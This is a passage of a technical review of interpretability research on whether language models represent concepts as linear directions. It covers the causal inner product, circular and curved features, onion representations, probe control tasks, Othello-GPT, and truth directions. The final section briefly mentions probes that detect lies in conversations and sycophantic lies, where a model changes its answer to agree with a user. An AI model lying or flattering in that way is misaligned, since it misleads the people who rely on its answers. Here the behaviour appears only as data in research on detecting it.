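Additivity may also hold for some features and fail for others. Lee and colleagues credit a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith with distinguishing the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear directions, from the strong version, that all are. If the strong version were true and every direction also had a single meaning, a long enough list of features would describe everything the network represents.

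There are now good reasons to reject the strong version. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers, so the vector's length helps encode position, whereas in Olah's definition length represents only a feature's strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features. The weak version is safe but not very useful, because a single example makes it true without showing how the next feature is represented. That example is enough for a finding about one tested direction, but a claim that a dictionary of directions captures all of a model's knowledge needs the strong version.

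### The causal inner product

Yao and colleagues point out that constant offsets, linear accessibility and additive composition do not require any way of measuring angles, yet researchers often support them with cosines. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find the right way to measure angles between concepts. They worked at the final layer, with the text vectors f(x) and word vectors g(y) of the formula that *All or None* uses for next-token probabilities. It implies that

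log [P(queen) / P(king)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)).

If the differences between the word vectors for king and queen, man and woman, and other such pairs are parallel, their shared direction is also a probe for gender in f(x). Constant offsets among the word vectors therefore make a concept linearly accessible in the text vectors. To intervene on gender, we need to add to f(x) a vector that has a positive product with the gender direction and a zero product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender.

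The word vectors and the text vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates, just as difference vectors and probes do, so converting one into the other requires an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles). Training does not supply one, because, as with queries and keys, the model's output stays the same under changes of coordinates that alter the angles. Park and colleagues therefore added a principle, that concepts which can vary independently, such as language and gender, should be at right angles. They call an inner product with this property causal, and used

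⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. To derive it, they assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the measured values of two such concepts are independent. Even then, one number per dimension remains free. They set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledged that they had no principle for doing so.

They tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned much better with the direction estimated from the other pairs than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The directions for most concepts were nearly at right angles to one another, apart from those for related concepts such as verb forms. Adding the gender vector to f(x) for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead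 of "king". In their tests, adding the gender vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the right angles should be expected even if the model has learned nothing. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can put all the words at right angles to each other, and invented categories then produce the same right angles as real ones. For example, suppose six words, a to f, each have their own axis, and the first three are called "bleggs" and the others "rubes". The direction from rubes to bleggs is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and the direction from b to a is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 0, so the two directions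 are at right angles.

Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, but random vectors in n dimensions are still almost at right angles. The cosines between them average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model that Golechha and colleagues tested. They ran the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group and found that joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, when they had expected opposite directions. They found the same pattern for nonsense categories and for word vectors from an untrained model.

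This reply makes near-right angles weak evidence that a model keeps concepts separate. The result on constant offsets is better supported, because Park and colleagues compared it with random word pairs. The larger inner products between related concepts also need an explanation other than chance. The steering experiment is still correct but adds little evidence, because adding αv to f(x) changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly αv·(g(queen) − g(king)), and for their choice of v this is the same alignment they had already measured.

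Researchers still use the method. *When Language Representations Interact* applies it to 28 contrasts between languages in three models and finds the contrasts largely separable. This separation is evidence about the models only if it exceeds what unrelated contrasts would show in the same space. The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept, and Golechha and colleagues note that truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious pairs of this kind.

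### Do linear interfaces force linear features?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes linear features necessary. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model then reads the stream through the linear maps that determine what an attention head copies and produce the final word scores. Because these maps have the same weights in every context, Saurez and colleagues conclude that any "communicable" feature must lie in a subspace of the activations that does not change with context.

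Layers do add their outputs to the residual stream, but the features in those outputs needn't combine additively. For example, a layer can add the vector (a, b, ab), whose third coordinate is the product of features a and b.

The premise about linear reading is only partly true. Normalisation comes before these maps. Saurez and colleagues prove that it sends a fixed direction to another fixed direction, except when every coordinate of the original direction is equal. But the feature's strength is divided by a number that depends on everything else in the context. Other parts of a transformer do not read linearly at all. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge this for the queries and keys that decide where a head attends, and it also applies to MLP blocks. In the example h = a + 2b, no linear function could read a. Three ReLU neurons can:

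ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) + 2ReLU(h − 2)

gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is exactly a. A feature that an MLP block reads therefore doesn't have to be linearly accessible beforehand.

The theorem's definition of "communicable" already assumes linear accessibility, since a feature qualifies if it occurs in several contexts and one linear function gives its value in all of them. It follows immediately that contexts with the same feature value agree along the reading direction w. The proof then splits each activation into a part that carries the feature and a remainder for which w gives zero. It includes the claim that there is only one such split, which is not true without a further condition. For the activation (5, 3) and the cat probe (1, −1), the part that carries "cat" could be (2, 0) or (1, −1), since the probe returns 2 for both. The first is what the network stored in that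 example, and the second is the part of the activation that lies along the probe. The theorem therefore establishes a fixed direction for reading a feature, but not a fixed direction in which the model stores it.

Their experiment supports the more modest conclusion that training with a linear output map favors making the answer linearly accessible in the last layer. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output map. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe did succeed in the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle. Earlier layers also feed into MLP blocks, so the experiment gives reason not to assume that information is linearly accessible there.

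Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's own activation can serve as the direction for its concept. They classified descriptions that did not name their category by comparing them with the category words. With no training, accuracy using the best attention head in LLaMA 3 8B was 84% for six classes of animal and 52% for six emotions. Guessing would give 17%. Picking the best head inflates these figures, but they are still decent evidence of shared directions for some concepts, and they don't depend on the theorem.

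### Inconsistent uses in the literature

Lee and colleagues found that some papers test the linear representation hypothesis, others derive theorems from it, and a large share cite it to justify a linear method such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. These papers often rely on results about layers or features other than the ones they study. The theoretical results, including those of Park and colleagues, concern the final layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch unexplained.

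Whether a feature appears linear also depends on the choice of data and how the feature is defined. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white. When the probes instead classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first definition might have concluded that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

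Lee and colleagues also found that researchers confuse a feature becoming linearly decodable with the model using it. They propose that every claim name a model, a location, a feature and a dataset, and that researchers use an intervention to test separately whether the model uses the feature. This would make the hypothesis possible to refute, while the weak version is practically impossible to refute. However, they count a feature as linearly represented if a linear function predicts it with a small enough average error. Garg and colleagues call this accessibility, and a feature can meet this standard without composing additively with other features.

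If the hypothesis fails for a particular model, layer and feature, theorems that assume it do not apply there. Lee and colleagues argue that measurements made with linear methods remain valid, but that there is less reason to choose those methods, because a nonlinear method might have found more. They cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately in several languages than comparable linear probes did.

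## Features with more than one dimension

The finding that a model represents X as a direction assumes that one number is enough to describe X. One number isn't enough for some concepts, such as the days of the week, which form a cycle rather than a line with two ends. Researchers have found concepts in language models that occupy a plane, a curve or a surface. Most of these still fit Olah's definition of a linear representation, because the model adds them to the other features in the activation.

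### When a feature cannot be split

Any two numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

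- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where δ(b) fixes b at zero, w is between 0 and 1, and the two parts never overlap. Some inputs then need fewer dimensions than the rest. Their example gives each breed of dog its own axis.

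A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are not separable, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The second condition is too strict, because a line can be drawn through any two of the seven points, and that is enough to make the feature a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores: the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and the largest share of inputs that fall in a narrow band around a line.

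To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder entries that point in similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this produced circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. The groups containing these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. Activations in these groups usually varied most with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

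### Two days after Saturday

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, they are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart and Saturday is at 257.1°. Adding two days to Saturday means rotating by 102.9°, which gives 360°, or Monday. In coordinates, the rotation goes from (−0.22, −0.97) to (1, 0).

If the days lay along a line instead, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, two days after Saturday would be 7, which isn't a day. Sunday and Monday would also be the farthest apart. One coordinate of the circle isn't enough either. Saturday and Wednesday both have a horizontal coordinate of −0.22, but two days after Saturday is Monday and two days after Wednesday is Friday, so no function of that coordinate can give both answers.

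A steering vector has a similar problem. The step from Monday to Wednesday, (−1.22, 0.97), doesn't mean "two days later" for every day. Adding it to Saturday should give Monday, but it gives (−1.45, 0), which is on the opposite side of the circle from Monday, halfway between Thursday and Friday.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven, and the 144 equivalent combinations for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

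They then changed the activations of Llama and Mistral at the token for the starting day. They reduced each activation to its top five principal components and fitted a linear probe that sends day α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They moved that point to another day's position and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. They also moved the point to other angles and distances from the center in layer 5 of Mistral, and found evidence that the angle encodes the day.

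This is strong evidence that the plane encodes the starting day in these prompts, since the interventions removed the information outside the plane. It doesn't show that the models find the answer by rotating the point. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah suggested that a continuous path between days would be a reason to treat them as one feature rather than seven. Mistral passed a version of this test, with "very late on Monday" lying closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" did, and "very early on Monday" lying closer to Sunday.

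Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. A line is also a good approximation for some ordered concepts. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) fitted a single ordered axis to three sets of words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Size adjectives such as "tiny" and "enormous" fitted best, followed by digits and then months.

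### Counting characters along a curve

Even a quantity that doesn't repeat can need several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted this character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can therefore predict a count accurately even when the model doesn't represent it along a single direction. For example, on the curve (t, cos t, sin t), the first coordinate gives t exactly, although the points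 don't lie on a line.

The six dimensions also affect the model's predictions. Removing them substantially increased its prediction error only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the part that represented the current count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, it can keep neighboring counts apart at similar activation lengths. On a line, 150 distinguishable counts would require some activations to be far longer than others, and normalization would then squeeze the activations together. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which an attention head does by taking a product. If the count and width were each a single number, the product would be 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, but 2,400 for a count of 30 and a width of 80, even though the second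 line has 50 characters left and the first has only 8. With curves, the head can rotate one to line up with the other so that the product peaks near the end of the line.

The geometry is simpler near the end of the network. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the representations curve only moderately for values from 1 to 15, so a flat boundary separates "break" from "don't break". On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a break above one without 91% of the time. Whether a straight direction describes a feature well can therefore depend on the layer and the range of values.

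The claim that the count lies on a curve is safer than the claim that the curve is a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's count representation with an idealized helix and found an R² of only 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300. Training the model to match the helix left an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for training on the task itself.

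### One curve, many dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a curve without showing that the curve is one object. Suppose it has to rebuild the seven points of the weekday circle, using dictionary entries that can have only positive strengths. Three entries 120° apart can reach every point, but six of the seven days would need two active entries. With one entry per day, each day needs only one. Training favors having few active entries, so a large enough dictionary will tend to contain all seven. A researcher would then count seven correctly labeled features, although the model has one variable with seven values.

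Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with character counts. Ten entries covered all 150 counts, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. For most counts, two entries were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them. The same representation can therefore be described as ten features or as one curve. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid but call the extra complication of the first a "complexity tax".

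Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which entries can cover a curve or surface.

- Capture: a small fixed group of entries acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape.
- Shattering: different entries cover separate regions, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

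One study trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where PCA plots showed curved arrangements for concepts such as age, temperature and color. For each concept, it added dictionary entries to the reconstruction one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, a pattern called dilution. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

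*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team is based, shows how this affects labels. An entry labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is at one end of the temperature curve, and an entry about extreme heat is at the other. Each label can correctly describe the inputs that activate its entry, but a reader can't tell from either one that the two entries belong to the same scale.

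The number of entries is thus a poor estimate of the number of concepts. A larger dictionary can use its extra entries for rare concepts or for finer pieces of a curve it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled this trade-off mathematically in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Two training runs may also give different dictionaries simply because they divided the same curve in different places.

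Finding which entries belong together is difficult. Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the angles between them, but entries for opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions (the cosine between Monday and Thursday is −0.9). When Bhalla and colleagues tested this method on entries for colors, days and temperature, it failed to separate the three concepts, which may partly explain why the earlier search found so few circles. Statistics on which entries are active together did separate them, and also revealed an unexpected scale for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such regrouping as a workaround, since many entries respond to more than one concept.

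Another approach builds the groups in from the start. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) studies dictionaries in which a group of entries acts as one unit. It notes that even when a group is large enough to represent a concept, training may not put the whole concept there.

### Onion representations

Circles and curves take up more dimensions than a line, but a researcher can still assign them their own subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case where this isn't possible. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running state, to memorize and repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

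The smallest networks gave each token the same direction at every position and recorded the position in the magnitude. This is like storing the digits 7, 3 and 5 as 7.35. To read the second digit, you have to identify the 7, subtract it and multiply the rest by ten. No linear function of the stored number does this for every sequence. Similarly, the GRU outputs the token with the largest magnitude, receives it back as input and removes it from the state. It can then read the next token. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

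They tested this by changing one stored token. In networks with 64 hidden units, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position, and the networks then repeated the edited sequence correctly 87% of the time. Interventions that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighboring tokens, worked 0% and 1% of the time. In networks with 512 or more units, interventions that assumed separate subspaces worked at least 91% of the time.

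The onion state is still roughly a sum of vectors, like the earlier example h = a + 2b, but researchers can no longer study one vector in it without knowing the others. Standard probes can therefore miss the information. In the 64-unit networks, neither a linear probe nor a small MLP could decode the full sequence, while a probe designed to peel off the layers decoded it almost perfectly.

No one has clearly shown an onion representation in a large transformer. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives only the GRU as an example, and most of the survey's transformer counterexamples to strong linearity are circles and spirals. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) may have the closest result. It presents evidence that a vector's length encodes how deeply a word is nested in its sentence, but calls this a working hypothesis and limits it to models with standard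 LayerNorm. Encoding one extra property in length is also much less than stacking several tokens along the same directions, as an onion representation does.

Normalization doesn't rule out onions, because dividing the whole vector by its size leaves the relative scales of its parts unchanged. Larger GRUs tend to use separate subspaces, which is a reason to expect fewer onions in large models. But language models also store many more features than they have dimensions, and researchers mostly search them with linear methods that would miss an onion. So the lack of examples is only moderate evidence that there are none.

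### Directions that hold for one kind of image

A concept can also have a direction in each of several settings but no single direction across them. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, October 2026) tested this in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. The test was whether the step from two to three is the same for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. The paper calls each kind of image a regime.

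Within a regime, they matched each image of a two with a similar image of a three and subtracted the vectors. They then checked whether each difference matched the average direction of the others more closely than differences between random pairs did. Over ten concepts, the direction was consistent within a regime in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When they compared differences in one regime with the average direction from another, agreement was better than random in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests.

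How often a step carried over between regimes varied widely by concept. The step from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests and young to old in 94.6%, but two to three did so in 46.9% and dry to wet in only 18.3%. Results also varied by model. In one network trained on labeled images, the step from two to three did no better than random for 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of regimes, while in a CLIP model, which learns from images with captions, it beat the random baseline for all 12.

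Neither percentage measures how strong the alignment is. Two groups of images with different average vectors will tend to show some consistent direction, so the within-regime test is fairly easy to pass. The CLIP model's 12 cross-regime cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within regimes. The directions share a component across regimes, but most of each direction is specific to its regime. So a researcher who finds a "three" direction in handwritten digits should claim it only for handwritten digits until it has worked on other images.

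### Which single-direction findings stand

Claims about what we can read from a single direction usually still hold when the feature has more dimensions, as claims about a projection of that feature. On the weekday circle, projecting onto the direction (−0.22, −0.97) gives 1 for Saturday, 0.62 for Friday and Sunday, and less for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Saturday. Learning that character counts lie on a curve doesn't make the probe for them any less accurate. A direction for "the text mentions a weekday" can also remain valid if the days lie on a cone, because every day then has a component along the central axis.

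Under Olah's definition, each day also has its own ray from the origin. But there are infinitely many such rays, including one for late on Saturday, so finding the Saturday ray doesn't show that it is one of the model's basic units.

Steering results hold for the changes the researcher tested. A vector that changes Monday to Wednesday can fail on Saturday, so its success on Monday doesn't establish a general "two days later" vector. The result also depends on the steering strength. Adding half the vector from Monday to Thursday gives a point near the center of the circle (0.22 of the radius away), where no day lies. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry*, an overview of the company's research, reports that steering along the curve changes behavior more cleanly than a straight steering vector does.

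If a feature has more than one dimension, claims that a single direction contains the whole concept are wrong. For example, "the model stores the character count as a single number" is false, even if a probe predicts the count accurately. Claims about removal are especially easy to get wrong. If a researcher deletes the Saturday direction from the weekday plane, the other coordinate still takes seven different values: 0, ±0.43, ±0.78 and ±0.97, so the model could still distinguish every day. If it still answered correctly, the researcher might conclude that it never used the weekday representation, even though the deletion removed only one of the representation's two dimensions.

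## Probe results and steering directions

An accurate linear probe shows that a linear function can extract a property from the model's activations, at least on data like the test data. It is harder to tell whether the model stores the property in that form, because the probe may have computed part of it. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to intervene on the model.

### What the probe could have learned by itself

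Suppose an activation has one coordinate for each of two yes-or-no features. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether exactly one feature is on, even if the network never does, while a linear probe can't. More generally, if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any property that the input determines. Its accuracy would then be evidence of what the probe can compute rather than what the network computes.

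Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or the probe's own ability to memorize. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" counts as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

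| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe does nearly as well on random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

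Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps its accuracy because many words have a usual part of speech.

A low score doesn't prove that the property is missing from the representation. Control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can recognize words, which depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

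Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by 0.28 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but other shortcuts could still contribute, because a control task can only rule out the shortcut it was designed for.

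### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization doesn't explain this, because a model whose training games excluded one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

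Probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty tested whether the model kept track of the board. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. The best probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong on more than 25%, so the probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself.

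Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe decoded a different state for one square, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without it. They concluded that the model represents the board, that this representation affects its moves, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

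Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels but only 75.0% with the labels "black" and "white", for which nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

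The relation between the two sets of labels suggests why the nonlinear probe had worked. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. No linear function of m and t can separate the colors, because its scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same sum as its scores for the two white cases. Two ReLU neurons are enough, however:

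ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

gives 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model also stores whose turn it is, a nonlinear probe can compute the color from two linear features. The linear probe's 75% fits this explanation as well. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the others would be right about 76% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier nonlinear method. Adding the "empty" vector removed a disc with 0.02 errors per position, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

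The finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves therefore survived a change in the assumed form of the representation, but the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear did not. Linear probes do read black and white poorly, but this result is specific to those labels. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model when they choose what to probe for. They give the hypothetical example of a model that computes gravity and has a neuron representing the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

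The board representation also doesn't fully explain how the model plays. Late in the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changes its moves at this point in the game, so the model may have more than one way to find them.

### A direction for truth

True statements tend to differ from false ones in ways other than truth, and a probe may detect one of these differences instead. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early truth probe failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with datasets of simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means. They probed Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement.

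In the 13B and 70B models, the probes often transferred between topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, for example, were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. To check that the probes weren't just detecting plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable. After "Paris is not in", for instance, the 70B model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. The model therefore linearly represents something related to truth beyond plausibility.

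They also added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was for true statements. The probes were trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish translations. In the 13B model, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13, while the difference between the average true and false activations scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Logistic regression adjusts its vector to avoid interference from other features, which helps it detect a property but doesn't help change the model's answer. In the 70B model the gap nearly disappeared (0.55 and 0.58).

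A direction can therefore classify truth well and have little effect on the model's answers. Conversely, the difference vector between likely and unlikely text was a poor truth classifier but scored 0.70 for its effect on the 13B model's answers. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this but noted that truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish dataset. A direction that changes the model's verdict therefore doesn't necessarily represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that they couldn't use their simple statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

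### Negation and a second direction

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with "not" by proposing two directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. We can write the part of an activation that depends on truth as

τG + τnP,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, n is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, G is the general direction and P is the one that reverses. Truth then lies along G + P for affirmative statements and along G − P for negated ones. If G and P are at right angles, a probe that has learned G + P from affirmative statements gives a true negated statement the score

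(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

The probe transfers to negated statements if G is longer than P. If they are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance, and if P is longer, it systematically classifies true negated statements as false. The failures on negation are therefore compatible with a general truth direction, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements will not isolate it.

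*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) suggests a simple meaning for P. In Llama-2, it found one direction for whether a statement is true, one for whether it would be true with any negation removed, and one for whether it is negated. The second equals τn. For example, "Lima is not in Chile" is true and negated, so τn is −1, which matches the fact that "Lima is in Chile" is false.

The balance between the two directions, P and G, changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38%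 of the variance related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers G dominated, and the probe transferred well to negated statements.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. It supports the two-dimensional account of layer 12 but narrows its scope. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They also found that truth became linearly readable in later layers for arithmetic and counting cities than for recalling facts, and that probes transferred less well when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the probes' directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks. A claim about "the truth direction" therefore needs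 to specify the layer, task and prompt.

### When truth probes fail to transfer

Two papers from 2025 reported further probe failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, 2025) found that probes for whether a model has answered correctly point in nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, and that mixtures of probes did not solve the problem. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably, which suggests that part of the problem was where and how the probes read the activations.

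*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one kind of data may miss it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the others. They failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

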